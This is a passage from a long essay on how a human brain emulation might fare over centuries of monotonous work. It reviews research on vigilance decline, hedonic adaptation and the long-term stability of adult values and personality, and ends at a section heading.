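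Jumping spiders become less responsive during a repetitive task, much as people do. Caffeine reduces this decline in the spiders, and stimulants reduce it in rats. Part of the decline therefore seems to depend on the brain's arousal systems, which a faithful emulation would copy. Dolphins have detected tones continuously for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time. An emulated human would need some equivalent of sleep unless its designers found a safe way to remove the need.

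### From shifts to careers

Laboratory studies provide very little evidence about what happens over years. Teichner complained that researchers typically tested each volunteer only once or twice. In two early studies, people missed considerably fewer signals with practice. Teichner suspected that motivation falls with each session and that this decline eventually cancels out the gain, but the evidence for that was Teichner's own experience as a volunteer. Training does carry over to later tests. Soldiers who received feedback while learning to detect improvised bombs did better in a later test without feedback, but their performance still declined during the test.

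Many people do monitoring work for years, including air traffic controllers, factory inspectors and nuclear plant operators. Workers who find their jobs monotonous tend to be less satisfied and more inclined to leave. This evidence is much weaker than the laboratory experiments, because it mostly compares different people in different jobs. Monotony may cause the dissatisfaction, but people who are already unhappy may find any job dull, and monotonous jobs often differ from others in pay, status and working conditions.

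Turnover makes long-term effects particularly hard to see. Workers who can't stand a monotonous job leave, so those still there after 20 years may be people it never bothered much. They may also have stayed because they had no better option. Errors are also hard to count outside a laboratory, because a fault that an inspector misses may never be found.

Job rotation, in which workers move between tasks, may relieve monotony, but employers also use it to spread physical strain and teach new skills, and it changes who people work with. If workers are happier afterwards, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from less monotony. Workers also go home every evening, whereas an emulation would get time off only if its operators allowed it.

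### An emulation's working day

The decline seen in the laboratory develops within a shift and goes away with rest, so it matters much more for how operators should schedule an emulation's work than for how long the emulation can live. Breaks would cause little delay, since at 1,000 times human speed a half-hour break takes 1.8 seconds of outside time, and two emulations could take turns so that one was always on watch. The operators could also start a rested copy for each short task, but then no copy would live a long life.

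Running an emulation fast could make monitoring the outside world much worse. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, the pointer on Mackworth's clock would move once every 17 subjective minutes and skip a step about once every 28 subjective hours. The sensible solution is to slow the emulation down or pause it until something happens.

Proper breaks should let an emulation do monotonous work competently for a day, and probably for many days. Over centuries, the bigger risk is that it stops caring whether it does the work well. A half-hour rest restored the attention of volunteers who had watched a clock for half an hour, but nobody has tested whether it would do the same after 50 years of such work.

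## How feelings return toward a baseline

An emulation with a monotonous job might still have a comfortable virtual home, good friends and a secure future. After 50 years, it might take no more pleasure in these than most people take in running water, and its dislike of the job might have faded too. When the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances fades, psychologists call it hedonic adaptation.

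### A moving reference level

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus, such as a weight, against the average of the ones they have met before. Later researchers applied the idea to happiness. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a widely used version, in which feelings depend on the gap between present circumstances and a reference level:

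feeling = present circumstances − reference level

new reference level = a × last period's circumstances + (1 − a) × last period's reference level

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. If a is 0.5, the reference level closes half of its distance from present circumstances each period. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week in the life of, for example, an encyclopedia seller who is used to three sales a day:

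| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reference level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A seller makes five sales on Tuesday and five on Friday, but Friday feels bad because Wednesday's success raised the level the seller compares each day against. By Sunday, the disappointment has almost gone.

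Taken literally, these formulas imply that nobody enjoys an average pizza. Frederick and Loewenstein therefore add a constant, c, for the pleasure or pain that an experience brings even when it exactly matches what the person is used to:

feeling = c + (present circumstances − reference level)

Pizza and sex have a large c, while an exam grade has a small one, because people judge grades mostly by comparison.

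The reference level doesn't always depend mainly on recent experience. Memoirs suggest that Russians who lost their fortunes by fleeing the 1917 revolution felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing their circumstances with their old wealth. An emulation might similarly keep comparing its life with the one it had in a body.

### The part that never fades

Suppose someone moves to a better home, and the extra happiness this gives them halves every two years (the numbers here are invented). The reference level then closes about 29% of the remaining gap each year. After t years, the share of the original effect that remains is:

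2^(−t/2)

Ten years contain five halvings, which leave 1/32 of the effect, or about 3%. Now suppose that 30% of the effect is permanent and only the other 70% fades:

0.3 + 0.7 × 2^(−t/2)

| Years since the move | Effect left if all of it fades | Effect left if 30% is permanent | Permanent part's share of all the extra happiness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 32% | 61% |
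| 50 | almost 0% | 30% | 88% |
| 300 | almost 0% | 30% | 98% |

If the whole effect fades, the move adds as much happiness in total as 2.9 years at its original strength, whether the person lives another 50 years or another 300. If 30% of the effect is permanent, the total is equivalent to about 17 years at the original strength over 50 years, and about 92 over 300. Even if only 1% were permanent, it would add slightly more happiness over 300 years than the 99% that fades.

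Researchers who follow people for 20 years could easily miss a permanent effect of 1% and conclude that those people had adapted completely. The mistake would hardly matter over a normal lifespan, but over centuries the missed effect could make up half of the total.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous study of hedonic adaptation was very small. In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 people who had experienced neither. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims rated their happiness above the midpoint of the scale. Many readers concluded that people adapt to almost anything.

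Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain why that conclusion was wrong. With only 22 winners, the study was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. The accident victims were much less happy than the comparison group, by 0.75 standard deviations. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, they couldn't tell whether the groups had differed before the win or the accident.

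The idea that happiness always returns to a baseline became the standard view. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen called this baseline the set point. Using data on twins, they estimated that genes account for 80% of the differences between people in the stable component of well-being, and suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller. The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because average height rose considerably during the twentieth century even though height is highly heritable. Heritability describes differences between people under existing conditions, so a change in those conditions can still shift a heritable trait for everyone.

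### Following people through major events

To measure adaptation properly, researchers need to question the same people before and after an event. The German Socio-Economic Panel has made this possible by asking a large sample about their life satisfaction every year since 1984.

In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years. On average, people's satisfaction changed when they married or lost a spouse, then moved back towards its earlier level, but individuals differed a great deal. The boost from marriage disappears within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, which summarises German and British data.

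Marriage may have a lasting benefit even if people's satisfaction later returns to its old level. Yap, Anusic and Lucas compared married people with similar people who stayed single, and found that satisfaction in the single group declined over the same years. The married people had returned to their old level, but they were probably still more satisfied than they would have been if they had stayed single. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that most panel studies had no such comparison group.

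Doré and Bolger (2018), in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, found that life satisfaction was already low for years before divorce, the death of a spouse or unemployment. If researchers use one of those years as the baseline, people who have recovered only partway can look fully adapted.

Unemployment is harder to get used to, at least in some studies. Clark, Diener and colleagues used 20 years of German data and could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but found little sign that men adapt to being unemployed. Luhmann and Intelisano list disability as another event with long-lasting effects. Older studies found that people with paralysis were nearly as satisfied as everyone else, but those studies compared them with other people and had no measurements from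 before the injury.

The largest synthesis is *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of 313 samples with 65,911 people that covered eight family and work events. Most events affected how people judged their lives more strongly and consistently than they affected day-to-day feelings. Whether people usually consider an event desirable did not explain its effects.

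Newer studies complicate the results for unemployment and bereavement. *Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) analysed several events together in data from 40,121 Germans, because events such as moving in with a partner, marrying and having a child often happen within a short period. Unemployment reduced satisfaction, but one of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Happiness and life events*, that the fall was small and temporary. It had been larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, the researcher said, when German unemployment was higher, and people may now find new jobs more easily. If so, the recovery isn't evidence of adaptation, because people's circumstances improved.

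The death of a partner or child caused the largest falls in that study. Asselmann and Specht (2022), in *Dramatic Effects but Fast Adaptation*, studied 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child, and found that the bereaved adapted fast.

A study of Swedish lottery players provides much better evidence about winners than the 1978 study. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after their wins and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. A large win made people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on how happy people felt, which they rated in a separate question, was much smaller.

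Together, these results have replaced the fixed set point with baselines that are usually positive, differ between people and can move. Luhmann and Intelisano report that most people's satisfaction is fairly stable over many years, but that about 20% experience large, lasting changes. Correlations between repeated measurements of well-being fall towards about 0.3 as the interval grows, compared with about 0.6 for personality. Replication Index (2026) adds that strict adaptation theory can't explain couples who live happily together for 50 years or more. Such couples are a select group, because unhappy couples often separate, but their happiness is still hard to explain if every source of it fades.

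### Why a mind might adapt

If happiness evolved to guide people's choices, it may work better when it fades. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for comparing possible actions. In their model, the body can produce only so much happiness or misery, and people can't rank two options whose expected happiness is almost the same.

Imagine a forager with a happiness scale from 0 to 100 who can't notice differences smaller than 1 point (again, the numbers are invented). If the scale covers everything from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, the forager can't tell apart two places that differ by fewer than 10 pieces. If most places offer between 480 and 520, a scale covering only that range is better, because the forager can then notice a difference of half a piece. But in a good season, when every place offers around 800, they would all score 100.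 The scale has to move up for the forager to tell them apart, and 520 pieces is then no longer delightful.

In Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale for happiness becomes a single jump as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero. Happiness goes from its minimum to its maximum at the result a person could expect from the best available choice. This benchmark shifts as people use their own past results and those of their peers to learn what is achievable. Lasting contentment brings no advantage in the model because evolution selects only for results. The model shows how adaptation could have been useful to our ancestors, but it does not test whether adaptation evolved for that reason.

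Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated the benefits with artificial agents that searched a grid for food. Finding food gave a reward, r, of 1, and most other squares gave 0. An ordinary agent learned from r alone. Other agents learned from a reward that could include two comparisons:

adjusted reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expected value) + w₃ × (r − aspiration level)

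The expected value is what the agent has learned to expect from that action, so this comparison makes familiar rewards less exciting. The aspiration level is a standard that the designer sets. The weights, w₁ to w₃, determine how much each part matters.

In one experiment, the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the ordinary agents collected 840 units of reward on average. Agents that learned only from the comparison with expectations collected 1,483, those that learned only from the comparison with an aspiration level collected 2,669, and those that used both comparisons collected 2,846.

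The ordinary agents did badly because they overvalued the old location. Each visit raised its estimated value, which could reach about 100 because the agents expected the food to keep coming. After the food moved, the estimate came down only after many visits without food. In agents that used both comparisons, the estimate settled near 1, so they soon searched elsewhere.

The comparisons could also do harm. Dubey and colleagues treat the adjusted reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and by that measure, agents with very high aspirations were very unhappy. They also performed poorly. On a larger grid, some agents with a fixed aspiration level began to avoid the food, because reaching it sent them back to squares they had learned to assign low value.

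These simple agents explored mostly at random, and better exploration methods might reduce their need for such comparisons. Still, the results suggest a risk in removing adaptation from an emulation to keep it happy. If its world changed over 300 years, it might keep pursuing old sources of satisfaction long after they had stopped providing any.

### Losing the feeling but keeping the value

People can stop feeling pleasure in something as they adapt to it and still value it as much as before. A woman whose surgeon restored her sight 20 years ago may rarely feel joy at being able to see, but she would give up almost anything else to keep her sight.

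Boredom differs from adaptation because it involves wanting to do something else. Someone can be completely used to a happy marriage without wanting to leave it. A good way to distinguish adaptation from value change is to ask what a person would give up to avoid losing what they are used to. If they used to make great sacrifices for their friends and now wouldn't make any, their values have probably changed.

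The lottery results fit this distinction, since large wins raised people's judgments of their lives more than their happiness. Similarly, Lawes and colleagues, in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, found no immediate effect of becoming unemployed on people's feelings, although people who lost their jobs involuntarily became less satisfied with their lives. These findings show that people's judgments of their lives can change more than their feelings do, although satisfaction with life is not the same as values.

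People can also adapt through a change in values. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a person with paraplegia who takes up Scrabble instead of tennis. If this person now cares less about sport, part of the recovery in happiness comes from wanting different things. An emulation could likewise become content with a restricted life by no longer caring about what it had lost, and a happiness questionnaire would not show why it was content.

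### Centuries of comfort and misery

Adaptation presumably runs on subjective time, because it depends on what the brain experiences. At 1,000 times human speed, a half-life of two subjective years passes in about 17.5 hours of outside time. If operators moved an emulation to worse surroundings on Friday evening and asked it how it felt on Monday morning, nearly seven subjective years would have passed, and more than 90% of any distress that fades with time would be gone.

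Over centuries, a single improvement would do little for happiness unless part of its effect were permanent. In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described the pursuit of ever better circumstances as a hedonic treadmill. If the happiness from a one-unit improvement halved every two years, keeping it at its original strength would require another 0.29 units of improvement every year, or about 88 units over 300 years. Experiences that remain very pleasant even when they are no better than usual avoid this problem. A short study also found some support for the idea that people adapt more slowly when a good change brings varied experiences and they take time to appreciate them.

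Strahilevitz and Loewenstein proposed in 1998 that people adapt faster to gains than to losses. If a gain and a loss caused equally strong feelings at first, but the happiness had a half-life of one year and the distress had a half-life of three, the loss would cause three times as much feeling in total. A long life with equal numbers of such gains and losses would contain more distress than pleasure, unless permanent pleasures made up for it.

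People can adapt to very bad conditions. Frederick and Loewenstein report that American soldiers held in solitary confinement during the Vietnam War, some for up to six years, found effective ways to cope. Studies of ordinary prisons find that distress declines over the course of a sentence, and so does boredom, until shortly before release, when prisoners become more frustrated. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that this is because prisoners have begun comparing prison with the freedom ahead. An emulation that expected to retire from a tedious job might find the last months hardest for the same reason.

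Noise is an exception. The psychologist Neil Weinstein interviewed people living near a new highway 4 months and 16 months after it opened. At the second interview they were just as irritated, and the proportion who thought they would never adjust had risen from 30% to 52%. An emulation could therefore suffer more over 300 years from a small, constant irritation in its virtual world than from a disaster it recovered from in ten years.

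Adaptation can also work by dulling a person's reactions to everything. Frederick and Loewenstein use the example of a prisoner to distinguish this from a moving reference level. A new prisoner may be too miserable to care whether the cell is seven feet long or nine. If the prisoner's reference level moves down, the larger cell starts to seem worth having, but if the prisoner's reactions become dull, the difference matters even less than before. After 300 years, a person whose reference level keeps moving could still be eager to improve their life, while someone whose reactions had dulled might be calm but unmotivated. These two people can't be distinguished in panel studies that record only average satisfaction.

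Happiness ratings become harder to interpret as lives get longer, because people may change how they use the scale. Someone who has been paralysed for years may rate their happiness at 80 out of 100 because they are comparing themselves with other paralysed people, or with their own despair just after the accident. An emulation that gives the same rating in its first and third centuries may be equally happy both times, or it may have forgotten how much better it once felt.

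## How far adult values change over decades, and what that predicts for centuries

An emulated person could be as content after 300 years as on the first day but care about quite different things. Psychologists have followed adults' values for up to 26 years. Average values changed modestly, mostly before people reached their forties, but individuals changed a good deal more than the averages did.

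### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed that people everywhere hold the same ten basic values but rank them differently. He arranged them in a circle, so that neighbouring values support each other and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who wants power over others, for example, will find it hard to care equally about everyone's welfare. The circle divides into four groups:

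| Group | Values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism (care for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people one knows) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

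"Conservation" here means keeping life safe, orderly and predictable. Protecting nature belongs to universalism.

In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate values from −1 (opposed to their own) to 7 (supremely important). Some people rate everything highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores measure how important a value is relative to that person's other values, so if one score rises, at least one other must fall.

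The circle fits groups better than individuals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the values of more than 30% of people across European countries did not fit the circle.

### Germans over 18 and 26 years

Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two German panels. The smaller one began in 1985 as a survey of young peace activists and sympathisers, and added questions about values in 1999. The paper gives this panel's size as 1,209, but the main analysis followed 242 people from an average age of 28 to 46.

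The larger one is the German Socio-Economic Panel, which also supplied much of the evidence on life satisfaction. In it, 7,833 people born at about the same time as the activists answered questions about their values an average of 2.5 times each, giving 19,566 sets of answers. Only 22% of them gave answers spanning the whole period from 1990 to 2016.

The table shows how far the average ratings moved. The figures for the general population are for people without higher education, who made up two-thirds of that sample. The standard deviations come from the first survey.

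| | Activists, 18 years (9-point scale) | In standard deviations | General population, 26 years (4-point scale) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.31 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.73 |
| Openness to change | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.73 |
| Conservation | +0.49 | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.56 |

The general population changed more, partly because they were younger when first surveyed, at an average age of 21. Most of their change happened between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. By 2016, when they were about 45, the importance they placed on conservation had started to fall again. The activists showed no net change in openness, but their average fell from 4.76 to 4.58 in the first ten years and then recovered. A straight-line projection from those ten years would have predicted about 4.4 for 2017.

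The wording of the questions explains some of these results. In the larger panel, the conservation questions were about the importance of a happy partnership and children, and the self-enhancement questions were about career success and being able to afford things. Much of the rise in "conservation" between the ages of 21 and 45 may therefore come from people starting families, which an emulation might never do. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so their rise is harder to explain this way, although many of them also became parents during the study.

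The activists' individual trends varied widely. Conservation scores rose by an average of about 0.11 points every four years, but the standard deviation of individual trends was about 0.17. If those trends followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the activists became less attached to conservation while the group's average rose. Steady trends accounted for only 3% to 6% of the variation in scores. Far more came from answers rising and falling between surveys, because of both temporary changes and measurement error.

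### The Netherlands and New Zealand

Two teams studied the same Dutch internet panel and reached partly different conclusions. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) used only the 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who had answered all seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Values changed most among Millennials, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. The importance of stimulation fell roughly three times as fast among Millennials as among baby boomers, and hardly any value changed significantly in the oldest generation.

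*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) covers 10,860 participants aged 25 to 70, including people who answered only some of the surveys up to 2019. On average, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Over 11 years, the rise in universalism adds up to about 0.23 standard deviations. Benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults but fell among older ones.

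*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Participants who held a value more strongly than others at the start mostly still did at the end. Older participants cared more about self-transcendence and conservation than younger ones did. Yet Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that participants became less attached to conservation over the three years, with a steeper fall among the older ones.

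All four long analyses found that values change more slowly after early adulthood, and they broadly agree that people become less interested in getting ahead of others. Leijen and colleagues found that power fell while achievement held steady, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that achievement fell. Part of this disagreement arises because the first team counted a question about social recognition as a measure of power, and the second as a measure of achievement. In a separate three-year study, *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, self-interest and materialism also declined.

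The evidence on openness and conservation is much less consistent. Openness fell and then levelled off in the German population, but recovered among the German activists. In the Netherlands, Leijen's team found that one part of openness, stimulation, fell while another, self-direction, rose. Conservation rose among the German activists, rose and then fell in the German population, and fell in New Zealand. These findings give no good basis for predicting that a very old emulation would be conservative.

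### Age or year of birth

The two Dutch teams disagree most about why old and young people have different values. Leijen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to generation, meaning that people born in 1940 had different values from people born in 1985 all along. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mainly to values changing as people age. Hedonism was the only value on which both teams found clear differences between generations, and it matters less to people born earlier.

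The disagreement is hard to settle because a person's age equals the current year minus their year of birth. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so data alone cannot fully separate the effects of aging, being born at a certain time and living through certain events. Researchers have to add assumptions, and the two teams added different ones. Leijen's team compared four broad generations and measured age only within each. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used ten narrower birth groups and allowed for economic growth and unemployment.

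Predictions for very long lives depend on separating the effects of age from the effects of when people grew up, because only the effects of age would build up. If 70-year-olds care less about excitement because they have lived for 70 years, a 300-year-old might care less still. But another 230 years would not reduce their interest further if the cause was growing up during or just after a war.

### Retest correlations and measurement error

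Retest correlations, the usual measure of rank-order stability, say more about individuals than averages do:

| Group | Time between testings | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Short studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 6 weeks | 0.75 |
| Dutch adults (Leijen and colleagues) | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| German activists | 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| German population | 9 years | 0.32 to 0.50 |
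| Dutch adults (Leijen and colleagues) | 12 years | 0.44 |

These figures depend heavily on the questionnaire. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues tested 270 people in their twenties with a different questionnaire and found average correlations of 0.69 over four years and 0.77 over the next four. Young adults' values are supposed to be the least stable, yet they appeared more stable over four years than Dutch adults' values did over one. Leijen's team measured stimulation and power with a single question each, which leaves a lot of room for error.

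Measurement error lowers a retest correlation even when nobody has changed. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If both testings are equally reliable, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

If a measure of values has a reliability of 0.72, scores from two dates would correlate at only 0.72 even if nobody's values had changed. An observed correlation of 0.54 would then mean a true correlation of 0.75.

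For the Dutch adults, the size of the correction depends on what counts as error. The agreement between answers to different questions about the same value suggests a reliability of around 0.7, and correcting for this raises the 12-year correlation from 0.44 to 0.63. But the correlation had already dropped to 0.53 after one year, and it fell by only another 0.09 over the next 11. If error and passing moods caused the whole first-year drop, the true correlation over those 11 years was 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83.

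The gap between 0.63 and 0.83 consists of real but temporary changes. For example, someone might care more about security in the year after a burglary and then stop thinking about it. Temporary changes don't accumulate, so 0.83 is probably the better starting point for a forecast over centuries.

### What personality research adds

Psychologists have followed personality traits, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, for much longer than values. Traits are a reasonable comparison because *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that the values it measured were nearly as stable as traits over three years. But traits describe how people usually behave, and someone could stay equally conscientious while changing what they work for.

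Newer evidence suggests that personality traits become little more stable after the age of 25, although psychologists used to think that stability kept increasing until late middle age. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and estimated retest correlations, over about seven years, of 0.54 for college students, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) combined newer data from 189 samples with 178,503 people and found little increase after 25. If the newer result is right, a person's character doesn't become steadily more fixed over a long life. Researchers also disagree about whether stability declines in old age, a dispute explained in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022).

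The longest follow-up lasted 63 years. In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils, aged about 14, on six characteristics, including perseverance and self-confidence. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) traced the survivors for *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, and 174 of them rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the simple correlations showed significant stability. A more complex statistical model gave stability coefficients of 0.26 for "stability of moods" and 0.22 for conscientiousness, but only the first was statistically significant.

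The study may understate how much of the teenager remained in the pensioner, because it used only one question for each characteristic and different people gave the ratings at each end. Even at age 77, participants' ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings from friends and relatives, so a teacher's rating from 1950 could hardly have predicted much. The study also began in adolescence, when personality changes quickly.

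Studies that began in adulthood found more continuity. Harris and colleagues describe 99 men who took the same personality test in 1947 and again 30 years later, at an average age of 77. The correlations for its 13 scales ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Among Harvard graduates followed from about age 22 to 67, the correlations for three traits ranged from 0.19 to 0.38. An emulation made from a 45-year-old would start closer in age to the first group, but 30 years would be only a tenth of its life.

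### Judges who changed their minds

Unlike questionnaires, which record what people say they care about, the votes of US Supreme Court justices record decisions with large consequences. The justices joined the court with decades of legal experience and could stay for life. Commentators usually assume that a justice who is conservative or liberal will remain so.

In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) tested whether the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937 changed ideologically over time. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, three shifted in more complicated ways, and only four remained stable. Even William Rehnquist, often cited as a consistent conservative, moved left. Justices' votes in their first term usually matched expectations, but most had begun to shift within ten years.

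Harry Blackmun moved especially far. In 1972, he dissented when the court struck down the existing death penalty laws. In 1994, he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". In an interview, he denied that he had become more liberal and said that the court had moved instead.

As that defence suggests, change is hard to measure, because a justice may vote for the liberal side more often when the cases change, even if the justice's views do not. Epstein and colleagues used a statistical method that compares justices who voted on the same cases and links those who never served together through colleagues who served with both. If all the justices moved the same distance in the same direction, their shift would appear in the results as a change in the cases. *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (Farnsworth, 2007) examines the problems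 with using these scores to detect change over time.

Votes also reflect more than values. A justice may learn how a law works in practice, defer to a precedent they once opposed, or respond to colleagues. The record is still a reason for caution about relying on an emulation's judgment, because a justice's decisions could become hard to predict within ten years, whatever the reason.

### Expecting to stay the same

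People do not reliably predict how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. People of all ages said that they had changed a lot but expected to change relatively little. The researchers concluded that people see the present as the point at which they became who they will always be.

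The evidence for an illusion depends on comparing, for example, how much change 30-year-olds predict with how much 40-year-olds remember. A gap between the two could mean that people underestimate future change, but it could also mean that they overestimate past change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied mostly on people's memories of their past selves rather than on measurements of actual change. People who like to think they have matured may exaggerate how different they used to be.

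A better test would record people's predictions about their values and measure those values ten years later. The panels already suggest that someone over 40 can plausibly predict little change over the next decade. The same prediction would be much less reliable over the next three centuries, so an emulation's sincere promise that its values will last should not reassure its operators much.

### Two forecasts for 300 years

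The average trends cannot continue in a straight line for centuries. If universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year for 300 years, the average person would end up 6.3 standard deviations higher, beyond almost anyone alive today.

Retest correlations are more useful because they can be extrapolated in different ways without leaving the human range. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) drew two curves that both fitted the existing retest correlations for adult personality traits. One fell towards zero as the interval between tests grew, and the other levelled off at about 0.55.

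Fraley and Roberts's model includes three processes. Chance events push people in new directions. People also choose and shape their surroundings, which then reinforce their existing habits and slow change. Finally, something constant may keep pulling each person back towards the same point. This could be their genes, a possibility researchers can investigate with twins, or surroundings that stay the same. Without such a constant, the model's correlations between earlier and later scores eventually reach zero.

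Two formulas show how much this matters. They describe true correlations, with measurement error removed, and their numbers are illustrative. "Drift" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply people would regret the change.

In the pure drift model, each person keeps 98% of their distance from the average each year, and random influences replace what is lost:

r(t) = 0.98^t

In the other model, half of the variation between people is a core that never changes, and the other half drifts more quickly:

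r(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9555^t

| Years between testings | Pure drift | Stable core plus drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Both models give about 0.80 at 11 years, close to the rough figure of 0.83 for the Dutch adults. Researchers could barely tell the models apart with a 20-year panel. Suppose they tested 1,599 people, as Leijen's team did, using a measure with a reliability of 0.72. After 20 years, they should observe a correlation of about 0.48 under pure drift and 0.50 with a stable core. The standard error of each correlation is about 0.02, nearly as large as the difference.

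The models' predictions for 300 years later differ greatly. If someone's concern for others is two standard deviations above average when researchers scan their brain, the best prediction with a stable core is that the emulation will still be one standard deviation above average, while under pure drift it is that the emulation will be average. In the pure-drift case, the emulation would be no more similar to its original on that value than a randomly chosen stranger is.

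Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, combined many longitudinal studies and estimated that stable influences account for 83% of the reliable variation in personality traits. Changing influences account for the other 17%, compared with 42% to 56% for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. The study didn't cover values, but if values resemble personality traits, their long-run correlation might be closer to 0.83 than to 0.50.

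Fraley and Roberts also found support for a constant in data on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. Their model's typical error was 0.186 with a constant and 0.250 without one. But those data covered only ages 1 to 30, so they show that something lasts from childhood into early adulthood, not that it lasts for centuries.

"Stable" in these studies can only mean stable over the period studied. Suppose the core also drifts, but so slowly that its correlation with its starting point takes 300 years to fall by half. After 20 years, the correlation would still be 0.95, and the core would look permanent in almost any study. An emulation could live long enough for such slow drift to matter.

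With only two rounds of testing, researchers can't tell a curve that is levelling off from one that is still falling. Fraley and Roberts recommend at least three rounds and preferably many more, while Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) considers three too few to separate lasting differences from temporary ones. The intervals between rounds also have to be long, because the two curves separate clearly only after several decades.

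Both formulas also assume that the spread of values in the population stays the same. If people's values changed by random steps of the same size each year and nothing pulled them back, the spread would grow to about 3.6 times its original size in 300 years. Many people would hold values more extreme than anyone's today. Nobody has observed minds for long enough to know whether the spread would stay the same.

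### When everyone changes together

Even a perfect retest correlation does not measure change that everyone shares. Both models could therefore be right about rank order while the whole population became kinder, crueller or more indifferent.

A group of emulations could change together in this way if they lived under the same conditions for centuries. Comparing them with one another would not reveal the change, just as the scores for Supreme Court justices can't reveal a shift that all the justices share. The operators would have to compare the emulations with something fixed, such as the answers they gave on their first day or a newly started copy of the original scan.

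Many researchers record only the relative importance of each value, so a person who came to care less about everything, by the same amount, would appear not to have changed. Raw ratings can rise or fall together, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu found among Dutch adults, who rated all the values lower when unemployment was high and higher when the economy was growing. An emulation that was slowly losing interest in life might rank its values the same way in its third century as in its first, and only the raw ratings would show that they all mattered less to it.

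## How a sense of remaining time shapes goals

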